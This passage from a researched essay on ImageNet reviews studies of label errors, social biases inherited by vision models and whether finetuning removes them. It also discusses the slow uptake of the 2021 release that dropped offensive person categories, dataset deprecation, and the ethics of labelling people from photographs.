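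Hard test sets can still be useful if people check the labels after selecting the pictures. Guo took the 5,735 validation pictures that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and 36 other models averaged 22% accuracy on them. About half of their errors were on pictures with wrong labels. In both ReImageNet and the labels of Beyer and colleagues, 444 of the 5,735 pictures show only the labelled category. The same 36 models averaged 44% on those, so the pictures were still difficult.

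## Do models trained on ImageNet inherit its biases?

Counts of the people and places in ImageNet's pictures show that the data are skewed, but they don't show whether models trained on the data make skewed predictions, or whether any skew remains after a model is adapted to another task. Experiments have found stereotyped predictions in models trained on ImageNet-1K. They have also found that such biases can persist after adaptation, although suitable new training data greatly reduce them. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2023, and many newer models are trained on much larger web collections.

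### Basketball and skin colour

In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) examined ResNet-101, a standard neural network trained on the standard 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1K. ImageNet Roulette, by contrast, could label images only with kinds of people.

The researchers looked for the pictures that best matched what the model had learned about a category. They changed each picture's pixels very slightly, in the direction that most increased the model's error, and repeated this up to ten times. Pictures that the model still classified correctly after ten steps were "prototypes", or good matches, and those it got wrong after one step were "criticisms", or poor matches.

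| Pictures of "basketball" | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 53% | about 55% |
| Prototypes | about 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

Stock and Cisse collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet that differed mainly in the skin colour of the people shown. The model labelled every picture of a Black person "basketball" and gave the other picture in each pair a different label. They also report that it very often labelled pictures of Asian people dressed in red "ping-pong ball".

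These examples do not show how often the model makes such mistakes. The researchers chose the pairs and do not say how many prototypes they inspected. The prototypes they display come from the test pictures, and ImageNet-1K has only 50 validation pictures of basketball, so the percentages are probably based on few pictures.

The cause is also uncertain. Black and white people appear about equally often in the training pictures of basketball, so counting people in that category alone would not have revealed a problem. Stock and Cisse suggest that Black people may be more common there than in other categories, which would make skin colour a useful clue. Such a clue can be strong in the full ImageNet, where Yang and colleagues counted by hand and found that people with dark skin make up 34.5% of "basketball player" but 6.2% of the average category of people. If a picture drawn from either with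 equal probability shows someone with dark skin, the chance that it comes from "basketball player" is 34.5 ÷ (34.5 + 6.2), or about 85%. Balancing the basketball pictures alone would not remove the clue, because it also depends on the other categories.

### What models learn without labels

Removing or correcting labels cannot help if a model learns stereotypes from the pictures alone. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for such stereotypes in two models trained on ImageNet-1K's pictures without the labels. iGPT learned by predicting each pixel from the ones before it, and SimCLRv2 learned by matching altered versions of the same photograph.

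Their method adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into pairs of concepts. Most people are quicker to pair pleasant things with flowers than with insects, and the test treats this difference in speed as a sign of association. Models have no comparable reaction time, so Steed and Caliskan compared the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a model uses to represent pictures. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

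Each test needs four sets of pictures. To test the stereotype about careers, X contains pictures of men, Y pictures of women, A pictures of careers and B pictures of family life. Every picture w in X or Y gets a score:

s(w) = average similarity of w to the pictures in A − average similarity of w to the pictures in B

The effect size, d, compares the two groups:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y together

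Suppose the pictures of men have an average similarity of 0.30 to careers and 0.25 to family life. Their average score is the difference, 0.05. If the figures for women are 0.26 and 0.27, their average score is −0.01. The two scores differ by 0.06, so with a standard deviation of 0.08, d is 0.06 ÷ 0.08, or 0.75. A d of 0 would mean that the average scores for men and women were the same, and a negative d would mean the reverse of the stereotype.

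To test whether a result could be due to chance, Steed and Caliskan repeatedly regrouped the pictures in X and Y at random. They counted a bias as significant if fewer than 10% of the random groupings gave a larger difference, a lenient threshold. Eight of 15 biases known from tests on people appeared in at least one model.

| Association | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 0.34 | 1.69 |
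| Men with careers, women with family | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 0.44 | not significant |
| Arab-Muslims unpleasant, other people pleasant | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Light skin pleasant, dark skin unpleasant | 1.26 | not significant |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| The same, with modern tools and weapons | 0.88 | 1.28 |
| Thin people pleasant, fat people unpleasant | 1.67 | not significant |

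The 15 tests on two models gave 30 results, and 13 passed the 10% significance limit, compared with about three expected by chance. The seven tests that found no significant bias in either model covered age, disability, religion, sexuality, stereotypes of Asian Americans and Native Americans, and the basic comparison of European Americans with African Americans. They all used fewer than ten pictures per group, which may have been too few to detect a bias. When Steed and Caliskan compared Black and white people again with 40 new pictures of each, iGPT strongly associated white people with pleasant pictures (effect size 1.16).

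They also had iGPT complete portraits of ten artificial faces, cropped below the neck. Women wore a bikini or low-cut top in 52.5% of their completions. Men were shirtless or wore low-cut tops in 7.5% of theirs, and wore suits or other work clothes in 42.5%.

### Stereotypes or brightness?

Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) later found a serious problem with the association test, which detected many "biases" even in an untrained network. In *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning visual models*, they applied an extended set of 39 tests to 11 models trained on ImageNet-1K without labels and, for comparison, to a network with random settings that had never processed a training picture.

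Sirotkin and colleagues suspected that the test pictures caused the biases found in the untrained network. Pleasant pictures, for example, tend to be brighter than unpleasant ones, and pictures of people with light skin tend to be brighter than pictures of people with dark skin. For 13 of the biases, they scrambled the pixels in the pictures of the groups being compared, which kept the colours but made the subjects unrecognisable. Eleven of the 13 biases remained.

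Steed and Caliskan had checked for false alarms by regrouping their flower and insect pictures at random, and found about as many as expected. But random regrouping also mixes bright and dark pictures, so it could not have revealed this problem. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) also found significant results in an untrained network and judged the biases in tests combining race and gender "likely false positives". The strong result for race in iGPT comes from those tests. Brightness is a less obvious explanation for the link between women and family life, but that result still needs to be compared with an untrained network's.

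The training method also makes a large difference. Sirotkin and colleagues compared models with the same basic design and the same training pictures. With a stricter limit of 1%, they found no biases in a model that had learned to tell how far a picture was rotated, but eight to twelve in models that, like SimCLRv2, had learned to match altered versions of pictures.

Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023), in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, found that the training method can reverse a bias. The model MAE associated light skin with pleasant pictures (0.96), while MSN associated dark skin with them (−1.09). The paper lists both as trained on ImageNet-21K. But all six models compared associated women more than men with family life, and Arab-Muslims more than other people with unpleasant pictures. Brinkmann and colleagues take these shared associations as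 a sign that the training data caused them, though shared features of the test pictures could also have caused them.

To test the influence of the data more directly, researchers used an image generator to make 159,393 altered versions of ImageNet-1K pictures, replacing men with women and women with men. They then trained two models, MoCo and MAE, from scratch with and without these pictures added to the training data. The association between women and family life fell from 1.25 to 1.04 in MoCo but rose from 0.50 to 0.55 in MAE. Gender imbalance in the pictures therefore seems to explain only part of the bias, unless the generated pictures were too unrealistic to correct it.

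*Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) reports that classifiers pretrained on ImageNet with labels strongly encode the age of faces and, less strongly, their race. Only the more complex models encode gender, and only for middle-aged faces. A model can encode age without using it in its predictions, and the study did not compare these classifiers with models trained on other datasets.

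### What survives adaptation

Developers usually adapt a pretrained network by finetuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. They can retrain the whole network, or freeze most of it and retrain only the last layer. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a very simple model to explain why an old habit might survive. The model multiplies each feature of a picture by a weight and adds up the results. Each training step adjusts a weight in proportion to the model's error and the value of the feature:

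change in weight = step size × (correct answer − prediction) × value of the feature

If a feature never occurs in the new pictures, its value is always 0, so its weight never changes. When the feature appears in later pictures, the model will still react to it as it did before.

To test this in real networks, Salman and colleagues planted a bias in ImageNet-1K by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures. They then adapted a network trained on the altered dataset to other datasets and measured how often adding the square turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

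| New training data | Only the last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| No yellow squares | Bias persists | Bias persists but is weaker |
| Yellow squares spread evenly over all categories | Some bias remains | Bias disappears |

The bias carried over even when only a small share of the original pictures had the square, and adding more squares did not consistently strengthen it. These results come from ResNet-18, a fairly small network. The bias was weaker in other designs when the researchers retrained the whole network.

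Salman and colleagues also found biases in models trained on the unaltered ImageNet-1K. These models tend to predict "chain-link fence" when a picture contains a chain-like pattern, and "tennis ball" when it contains a yellow circle. The researchers adapted such a model to CIFAR-10, which has neither category, and added the pattern or the circle to the test pictures. The additions shifted the model's predictions heavily towards particular CIFAR-10 categories, even after full retraining, but had no such effect on a model trained only on CIFAR-10. This is the most direct evidence that biases learned from ImageNet itself persist after adaptation, but these biases do not concern people.

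The researchers tested a social bias using CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They trained a model to tell old faces from young ones on 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women, so it learned to associate men with old age. They then retrained it on only women, half old and half young. It still tended to call men old, whether they had retrained the last layer or the whole network. Adding men to the new data did not remove the bias when they retrained only the last layer. The paper's main text describes this dataset as half men, but the appendix gives their share as 20%, so the correction may have been weaker than the main text suggests.

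### When new data undo the bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, asked how much new data it takes to correct an inherited bias. They retrained the whole network in every experiment. They deliberately biased a model by training it to classify people in CelebA as men or women, and compared it with models trained on other attributes, such as wearing a hat. After finetuning on 1,024 pictures, the biased model gave more biased results than the others for only four of 11 new attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

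Inherited bias was more likely when an attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the new data, or was harder to recognise than gender. It faded with more data, and for the attribute "bags under the eyes", the starting model no longer mattered after about 4,096 pictures.

The researchers then changed MoCo's finetuning data, raising the share of women among people with bags under their eyes. In their test pictures, that share was 20%. The table shows the results. Performance is the chance that the model scores a picture with the attribute higher than one without it. The gap is the false alarm rate for women minus the rate for men.

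| Women's share of people with bags under their eyes | Performance | Gap in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Raising the share from 20% to 30% cut the gap by about two fifths without reducing performance. Giving existing pictures of women more weight narrowed it from −0.45 to −0.34. The finetuning data were also skewed, so not all of the original gap was inherited. The experiment shows that a developer can reduce the total bias, whatever its source.

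A similar correction worked for objects. Wang and Russakovsky finetuned models on 128 pictures, 10% from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO, which mostly covers richer regions. Given five guesses, a model pretrained on 200 of ImageNet's categories recognised 8.4% of the objects in Dollar Street, compared with 13.1% for a model pretrained on the more geographically varied GeoDE. Doubling Dollar Street's share to 20% raised the ImageNet model's score to 21.7%. Adding thirteen Dollar Street pictures therefore helped more than pretraining on GeoDE instead of ImageNet, although all three scores are very low.

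The two teams' results mostly agree. A bias tends to fade when developers retrain the whole network on pictures that contradict it, and to survive when the new data contain no such pictures or most of the network is frozen. Richards and colleagues narrowed a regional gap by retraining only the last layer on Dollar Street, so freezing does not always prevent a correction. Freezing is attractive for large models because retraining them is expensive. Meta, for example, kept *DINOv3* frozen in a comparison with models that needed full finetuning.

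### How much of today's bias comes from ImageNet?

No study cited here estimates how much of the bias in current vision models comes from ImageNet. Models trained from scratch on other web collections have similar biases, even though ImageNet's direct share of those biases should be close to zero. For example, Girrbach and colleagues found a link between LAION-400M and gender bias in models such as CLIP, which is not evidence of ImageNet's influence.

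LAION-400M also contains harmful associations. Girrbach and colleagues found that people who looked Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often in pictures whose captions contained words about crime as in the collection overall, and people who looked Black about one and a half times as often. White people appeared 22% less often. Replacing ImageNet with a larger web collection therefore does not remove the problem and may make it worse. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) found more problematic gender associations in CLIP and BiT-M than in other pretrained models, and attributed them to larger and noisier training data. BiT-M was trained on ImageNet-21K, so the full ImageNet may be worse than ImageNet-1K, but other differences between the models could also explain the result.

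The effect of bias in these newer models also depends on whether developers train them further. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that biases inside models such as CLIP carry over when the models match pictures with text without further training. *From Global to Local* (2025) studied CLIP as a component of systems that answer questions about pictures or write captions. A model that had worked better for one demographic group did not necessarily favour the same group after adaptation. The amount of bias the researchers measured in CLIP also depended on their test data.

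In models that combine vision with language, pictures are only one possible source of bias. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested several such models on 2,000 faces balanced by race and gender. Two models with the same vision component and training procedure, but different language models, differed in which racial groups they confused. On tightly cropped faces, one family of models made more gender mistakes about women and the other made more about men. An audit of the training pictures alone could not have predicted these differences.

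*BiasIG* (2026) compared eight image generators and found less explicit bias in advanced models, but all eight had trouble depicting social relations such as interracial couples. Implicit bias was strongest for race and age.

It is also unknown how much ImageNet contributes to bias in the models that developers still pretrain on it. Measuring this would require training the same model in the same way on ImageNet and on other datasets, then adapting each version to the same task.

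None of these studies provides evidence of harm to actual people. They measure labels, similarities and error rates on test pictures, and none tracks a system in use or the people assessed by it. Steed and Caliskan mention HireVue, whose software assessed job candidates' video interviews, as an example of where biased models could do harm, but they did not test the software or show that it relied on ImageNet. To establish such harm, researchers would need to know how a company had pretrained its system, obtain the system's results for different groups, and check whether a version pretrained on other pictures produced different results.

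## Did the corrected ImageNet replace the old one?

In March 2021 the ImageNet team put a new version of ImageNet-21K on its website. This Winter 2021 release leaves out the categories of people that the team had judged unsafe or too hard to picture, and it is the only full version the team now offers. Hardly anyone switched to it at first. For their history of the dataset, Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 pretrained vision models and found only one that had been trained on the new release. Both versions appear in papers from 2025 and 2026.

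### What the release removed

| ImageNet-21K | Fall 2011 | Winter 2021 | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 21,841 | 19,167 | 2,674 |
| Categories of people | 2,832 | 158 | 2,674 |
| Images | 14,197,087 | 13,153,500 | 1,043,587 |
| Images, counting repeated ones once | 12,845,700 | 11,861,470 | 984,230 |

These numbers match the team's earlier review. The 1,593 unsafe categories and 1,081 non-visual ones add up to 2,674, and their 600,040 and 443,547 images add up to 1,043,587. But the announcement on the ImageNet website gives 2,702 filtered categories, 28 more, without explaining the figure. A copy of the release on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, also has 2,674 fewer categories than the old version, so 2,702 is probably a mistake or a number from an earlier list.

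The new release keeps about 93% of the images.

### What it left in

The team removed whole categories and did not review individual pictures. In ImageNet-21K the same photograph can appear under several labels, so deleting one category leaves copies in others. Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 images from 1,424 of the removed categories still in the new release under a different label, about 2.5% of the images removed. Some cases are harmless, such as "songstress" pictures that remain under "singer". Others are worse, such as "cover girl" pictures under "G-string" and "lover" pictures under "bosom". The team could probably have caught most of them by comparing image files.

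The 158 remaining categories of people also contain disturbing pictures. According to Luccioni and Crawford, the "model" category consists almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic. "Sleeper" includes people photographed without their knowledge on trains, in parks and in bed, and "birth" includes a close-up of a woman giving birth. Thousands of pictures show identifiable people, including children.

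Luccioni and Crawford give examples rather than a count for each category, and one of their claims may be too sweeping. They write that the "rapper" category contains only pictures of Black men, but in the ImageNet team's manual count, people with dark skin made up 66.4% of that category. Both could be true if workers classed some of the men's skin as medium.

### Which version did pretrained models use?

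Luccioni and Crawford took their 65 models from timm, a large library of pretrained vision models. The right-hand column covers the 20 models from 2022 and 2023, after the new release appeared.

| Training data | All models | Models from 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's copy of the Fall 2011 release | 32 | 4 |
| Fall 2011 release | 24 | 9 |
| Microsoft's copy of the Fall 2011 release | 6 | 6 |
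| ImageNet-21K-P, a reduced version | 2 | 0 |
| Winter 2021 release | 1 | 1 |

The 65 models reflect fewer than 65 separate choices of dataset, because developers usually train several sizes of a model on the same data. The 20 later models belong to five families, one of which used the new release. The survey also covers only published models, and Luccioni and Crawford note that nobody outside the companies can tell how many commercial systems use ImageNet.

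Private copies explain much of the result. Google's copy has two extra categories, "picture" and "bleacher", and Microsoft's lists the labels in a different order, but both keep the categories that the ImageNet team removed. A company with its own copy doesn't need to visit the official website, so it may not notice that the dataset has changed.

Such copies probably became more important because the team disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 and offered no replacement for more than two years. During that time, anyone who wanted ImageNet-21K had to get it elsewhere. Luccioni and Crawford point to file-sharing sites such as Academic Torrents, which still lists an *ImageNet-21K-P dataset (processed from fall11_whole.tar)*, made from the old release. The site also lists the new release, as *ImageNet21K (Winter 2021 Release)*, and the data-loading library datadings directs users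 to that copy if they have trouble with the official download.

Researchers also have a scientific reason to stay with the old data. To show that a new design is better than an earlier one, they need to train both on the same pictures, or the data could explain the difference. Researchers who later compare their own designs with that one have the same reason to use the old data. *Native Segmentation Vision Transformers* (2025), for example, follows earlier work in pretraining its larger models on "ImageNet-22k", another name for the full dataset.

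Switching to the corrected version might reduce accuracy only slightly. ImageNet-21K-P leaves out about half the categories and 13% of the images, and models trained on it did as well as models trained on the full dataset, or better. This is only indirect evidence, because the categories removed were small ones rather than categories of people, but the Winter 2021 release removes a smaller share of the images.

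### Papers and downloads since 2025

A paper that calls its training data "ImageNet-21K" or "ImageNet-22K" could mean either release, but the number of categories usually settles the question.

| Categories | Version | Made from |
|---|---|---|
| 21,841 | Full dataset, or Microsoft's copy | Fall 2011 |
| 21,843 | Google's copy | Fall 2011 |
| 19,167 | Full dataset | Winter 2021 |
| 11,821 | ImageNet-12k, the largest categories | Fall 2011 |
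| 11,221 | ImageNet-21K-P | Fall 2011 |
| 10,450 | ImageNet-21K-P | Winter 2021 |

By this test, some recent work has switched to the corrected release. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) names the Winter 2021 release and its 19,167 categories, and *Thicker and Quicker* (2025) uses the version with 10,450. *VISReg* (2026) reports pretraining on 14.2 million images, the size of the old release. *Native Segmentation Vision Transformers* gives about 16 million images in 22,000 categories, which matches neither release, though its category count is closer to the old one. *CanViT* (2026) uses "ImageNet-21k", chosen for its variety of scenes. These papers are too few to show which release is more common.

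Developers also reuse models trained on the old data, and these models would remain in use even if every developer switched to the new release today. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) builds multimodal language models from existing image models, including BEiT and ViT. Luccioni and Crawford's survey lists BEiT models trained on the Fall 2011 release and ViT models trained on Google's copy of it. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unusual pictures, tests several models finetuned on ImageNet-12k.

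How much this matters depends on what a model keeps from its training. Developers who adapt a classifier normally replace its final layer, which holds the old categories, so the adapted model can no longer output an insult from the person subtree. *VISReg* learns from the pictures alone, so the insulting labels play no part in its training. But an old classifier that keeps its original 21,841 categories can still output the labels that made ImageNet Roulette notorious. No study cited here compares models trained on the two releases to see whether the removed categories affected the models in other ways.

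Dataset hosts continue to offer both. Hugging Face's *All the ImageNets*, a collection of tested copies, showed these recent downloads in March 2026:

| Copy | Recent downloads |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (one copy) | 95,100 |
| Fall 2011 release | 4,930 |
| Winter 2021 release, three versions together | 692 |

People downloaded the old release about seven times as often as the new one, even though the page for the old copy, Hugging Face's *ImageNet-22k*, carries a clear notice that the newer release has replaced it and that some of the removed categories are offensive or sensitive. Downloads are a rough measure, since one project can download the same files repeatedly.

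Many more people use ImageNet-1K, which the update did not change. *Growing to See* (2026) trains all its models on the 1,281,167 pictures of the original ImageNet-1K, the version with visible faces.

### Other datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Datasets often remain in use even when their makers withdraw them completely. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite three collections of pictures of people. Two of them, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, were withdrawn in 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, taken from the web without their consent. DukeMTMC was surveillance footage from the Duke University campus, and its makers had broken the terms of their ethics approval.

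| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset after withdrawal | still on two file-sharing sites | not found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Repositories still offering pretrained models | 20 | none found |
| Uses in 2020, in a 20% sample of papers | 54 | 73 |

If the sample is typical, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M about 270 times and DukeMTMC about 365 times, mostly through derived datasets. Peng and colleagues call their counts lower bounds because they could not find every derived dataset. They compare the problem to the continued citation of retracted scientific articles, which often happens because the researcher's copy has no retraction notice.

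The makers of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC did little to discourage further use of the datasets. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", and a maker of DukeMTMC apologised in Duke's student newspaper but not on the dataset's website. Researchers who found a copy elsewhere had no official notice explaining why they shouldn't use it. ImageNet's team was more open about its reasons in its announcement, but did not ask anyone to delete the old release.

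Asking researchers to delete a dataset may not end its use either. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) report in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* that researchers still widely used and cited 80 Million Tiny Images after its makers had asked them to delete their copies. The paper does not count these uses or compare them with use before the withdrawal.

Restrictions on a dataset also tend to disappear when someone trains a model on it. ImageNet's terms allow only non-commercial research and education, but Peng and colleagues found nine software repositories that offered models pretrained on ImageNet under commercial licences. Representatives of the popular tools Keras and PyTorch suggested in online discussions that commercial use of such models was generally acceptable, but declined to give an official answer. So even a stricter licence on the new ImageNet might have had little effect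 on models already trained on the old one.

### Does deletion destroy evidence?

When ImageNet's pictures disappeared, Crawford and Paglen objected that deleting a dataset makes a model's faults harder to trace. They also regard such datasets as part of the history of AI, and worry that later researchers will be unable to study how people were classified.

One of Crawford and Paglen's examples is a drone system for spotting violent people in crowds, which its makers trained on pictures of 25 volunteers pretending to punch, stab, shoot, kick and strangle. Crawford and Paglen suspect that such pictures differ greatly from real violence, but outsiders can't check because the full dataset is not public. The example shows why access to training data matters, although nobody had deleted any data in this case.

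For ImageNet, the loss has been smaller than feared because the old release never disappeared. This let Luccioni and Crawford compare the two releases and trace pictures from deleted categories, but it also let developers keep training models on them. Unofficial copies are imperfect evidence, however. The one on Hugging Face leaves out very small images, shrinks large ones and contains 14,146,391 images, about 50,700 fewer than the original. An investigator could not rely on it to establish exactly which pictures a model was trained on.

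Keeping everything public would continue to expose the people pictured, so Crawford and Paglen call for ways to give researchers access without causing further harm. Luccioni and colleagues, including Crawford, propose a framework in which a dataset's makers keep a complete copy and open it only to approved researchers who want to audit it. This seems the best answer to the objection, because auditors need the data but the general public does not. However, the makers would still be keeping people's photographs without their consent, and they would decide who may investigate their own work.

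### Marking a dataset as withdrawn

Luccioni and colleagues want dataset makers to publish a formal report when they deprecate a dataset (tell people to stop using it). The report would give the reasons, a timetable, a way to appeal, and rules for access afterwards. In their fictional example, a laboratory withdraws six million pictures of faces, emails everyone who downloaded them, allows 30 days for appeals, and asks other websites to replace their copies with a notice.

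They also propose a permanent identifier for each dataset, like those journals give to articles, and a central register of withdrawn datasets. They cite research that found such identifiers for only about 3% of computer vision datasets. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) suggests that the sites hosting datasets could help by assigning a new version number whenever a file changes. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes letting government agencies or industry groups deprecate a dataset, since some makers abandon their work and others may not want to admit a fault. It also allows for partial measures, such as updating a dataset while keeping its sound parts, which is closer to what happened with ImageNet.

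A register would help well-meaning researchers who don't know that a dataset has changed. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that it would not reach private copies in companies, and the download figures for ImageNet suggest that many people will ignore a notice or never read it. Conferences have more influence, because researchers need to publish at them. Luccioni's and Peng's teams both recommend that conferences require authors to check whether their data have been withdrawn.

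For ImageNet-21K, the check could simply be to ask authors to state the release and number of categories, and to justify any use of the Fall 2011 version. Authors could justify using it to reproduce an earlier result or audit an old model, and the requirement would give those who had just downloaded the first copy they found a reason to switch.

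## Is it ever sound to label people from photographs?

The corrected release of ImageNet-21K still sorts people into 158 categories, and some critics object to sorting people at all. Crawford and Paglen argue that deleting offensive terms or evening out the mix of people cannot repair such a dataset. Their essay appeared two days after the ImageNet team announced plans to do both. In 2024, Luccioni and Crawford went further and recommended creating datasets without assigning categories to people.

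Together, the two works make the following argument:

1. Anyone who sorts people into categories has to decide which differences between them matter and who belongs where.
2. Those decisions are political, and nobody can make them from a neutral position.
3. Deleting labels or changing the mix of pictures only replaces some of these decisions with others.
4. Labelling someone's identity from a photograph assumes that the identity is fixed and visible, and it is neither.
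5. Labelling people without their consent denies them a say in how others define them, which is a harm in itself.
6. Therefore, no amount of curation makes it acceptable to label people from photographs.

The first three claims support the view that no dataset is neutral. But a dataset that isn't neutral could still be acceptable, so the conclusion also depends on the claims about visible identity and consent.

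### Can a dataset be neutral?

Crawford and Paglen's best evidence comes from datasets that label race and gender. UTKFace, a collection of over 20,000 faces from the University of Tennessee, gives each person one of two genders and one of five races: white, Black, Asian, Indian or "others". Societies have defined races differently. Apartheid South Africa used four groups and reclassified some people several times, while the American "one-drop" rule classified anyone with even one African ancestor as Black. A researcher who wants to balance a dataset by race must first choose which racial categories to use.

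More detailed measurements do not avoid the problem. After critics showed that IBM's face software often failed on darker skin, the company collected almost a million photographs from Flickr. It measured skull shape and facial symmetry as well as age, gender and skin colour, aiming for an even spread of these traits. Crawford and Paglen compare this with the nineteenth-century practice of measuring skulls to rank races by intelligence. They add that the scientists who looked for criminality in people's features were often liberals and socialists who hoped to make justice fairer.

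Good intentions don't validate a measurement, but IBM was trying to make software work on more faces, not to infer anyone's intelligence. Crawford and Paglen's stronger complaint is that better face recognition makes surveillance more efficient. That objection is to how people use the data, and it would apply even if the categories were perfect.

Some classifications are better than others. Until 1972, the Library of Congress classed books on gay subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes". It changed the heading after a long campaign by a group within the American Library Association. Crawford and Paglen tell this story themselves, and it is a reason not to treat every revision as swapping one arbitrary choice for another. The new heading was presumably not neutral either, but it was an improvement, as was removing the slurs from ImageNet.

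In *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, Jaton (2021) argues that biases in a dataset are not bad in themselves, because they define what a model has to learn and let researchers measure its performance. A grower who labels tomatoes as ripe or unripe also imposes a standard, and the sensible question is whether it suits the purpose. The absence of a neutral dataset is a good reason to ask who chose the categories and why, but not enough of a reason to stop labelling.

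### Does identity show in a picture?

Luccioni and Crawford call the labelling of identity from images "automated essentialism". An essentialist about mothers, for example, believes that all mothers share some fixed quality that makes them mothers. Automated essentialism adds the belief that a machine can detect this quality in a picture. Such labels describe the whole person from a photograph of one moment, and Luccioni and Crawford ask why a person hanging up laundry should be a "washerwoman", or a person playing the piano a "rock star".

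A classifier can work from patterns that recur in its training pictures, without any such essence. This is how the ImageNet team's network could recognise "ancients" from old artefacts. It is a mistake to treat the output as a fact about the person. ImageNet made that mistake more likely because its categories for people name who they are rather than what a picture shows them doing.

Historical research helps explain why this seemed reasonable. In *Bringing the People Back In* (2020), Denton, Hanna and colleagues proposed studying the histories and values behind datasets as well as their contents. Most of the same researchers then wrote *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), a history of ImageNet based on the main texts about its creation and influence. They found three recurring themes: the drive to collect more data, the belief that meaning can be computed, and the tendency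 to keep the work of labelling out of sight.

According to this history, ImageNet's makers came to treat the meaning of a picture as something any viewer can read off it. This belief matters most for labels of people. If it is true, it doesn't matter which workers answer, and more votes will settle a disagreement. That is reasonable for cats, where a worker who is unsure may have missed something. But two workers who disagree about whether a man looks like a "hypocrite" may have different ideas about people, and a majority vote would only record the more common one. The history relies on what people wrote, so it can explain the reasoning behind the design but cannot show how often the labels were wrong.

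### Four labels compared

How much a photograph can support depends on the label.

| Label | What a picture can show | What the label adds | Is the inference sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | A person moving through water | Nothing, if it means someone swimming now | Yes |
| Nurse | A uniform and a hospital ward | A job and a qualification | Only where clothing is a reliable guide |
| Mother | A woman holding a child | A family relationship | Not from the picture alone |
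| Debtor | Clothes and surroundings | Money owed to someone | No |

The label "swimmer" is safe only if it describes what someone is doing at that moment. Luccioni and Crawford point out that ImageNet-21K has two categories called "runner", one for anybody who is running and one for trained athletes who compete in races. A photograph can show whether someone is running but not whether they are a trained athlete, since an athlete might be photographed sitting in a café and a person running might just be late for a bus.

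Yang and colleagues suggest safety monitoring as a use for the label "swimmer". An alarm system at a pool has to detect a person in the water, perhaps one who has stopped moving, and needs no other facts about them, so the objection that identity is not visible doesn't apply. The objection about consent still does, because the system films people in swimwear and its developers needed pictures to train it. But a pool can address this by warning its visitors and deleting the recordings, and developers can address it by recruiting volunteers.

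The label "nurse" requires a further step, inferring a job from clothes. Suppose 20 nurses and 10 care assistants on a ward wear the same tunic. A program that labels them all "nurse" is wrong about a third, while "person in a tunic" is right for all 30. If the hospital gives the tunic only to nurses, the inference works for staff on duty, but a model can't learn that local rule from web pictures of hospitals in many countries.

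The label "mother" depends on a fact that is not in the picture, so a sharper photograph or a better model would not supply it. The woman holding the child could be an aunt or a nanny. In a family album the guess would often be right, but only because of what the viewer already knows about albums. The errors would mostly affect people whose families don't fit the usual pattern.

Evidence of debt is in contracts and bank records. Homeowners with mortgages and students with loans are debtors, but you couldn't tell by looking at them. A model trained on pictures labelled "debtor" would probably learn to detect whatever signs of poverty or worry appear in search results for the word. Even if its guesses were slightly better than chance, they would be based on people's resemblance to strangers. Crawford and Paglen liken such labels to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character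 from faces and bodies, and the comparison is fair for "debtor".

Appearance is an unreliable basis for labeling someone a "nurse", because the inference depends on a convention, and it cannot establish that someone is a "mother", because that depends on a fact outside the picture. The essentialism objection is strong against "mother" and "debtor" but does not apply to "swimmer".

Labels could name the activity instead of the person, as Yang and colleagues considered doing for "basketball player". "Nurse" would become "person bandaging an arm", "mother" would become "person holding a child", and "debtor" would disappear. But some action words also go beyond what a picture shows. Whether one person is strangling another or practising judo depends on what both of them intend. Crawford and Paglen note that the training pictures for a drone system meant to spot violence included no category for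 harmless actions that look violent.

### Smiling and being happy

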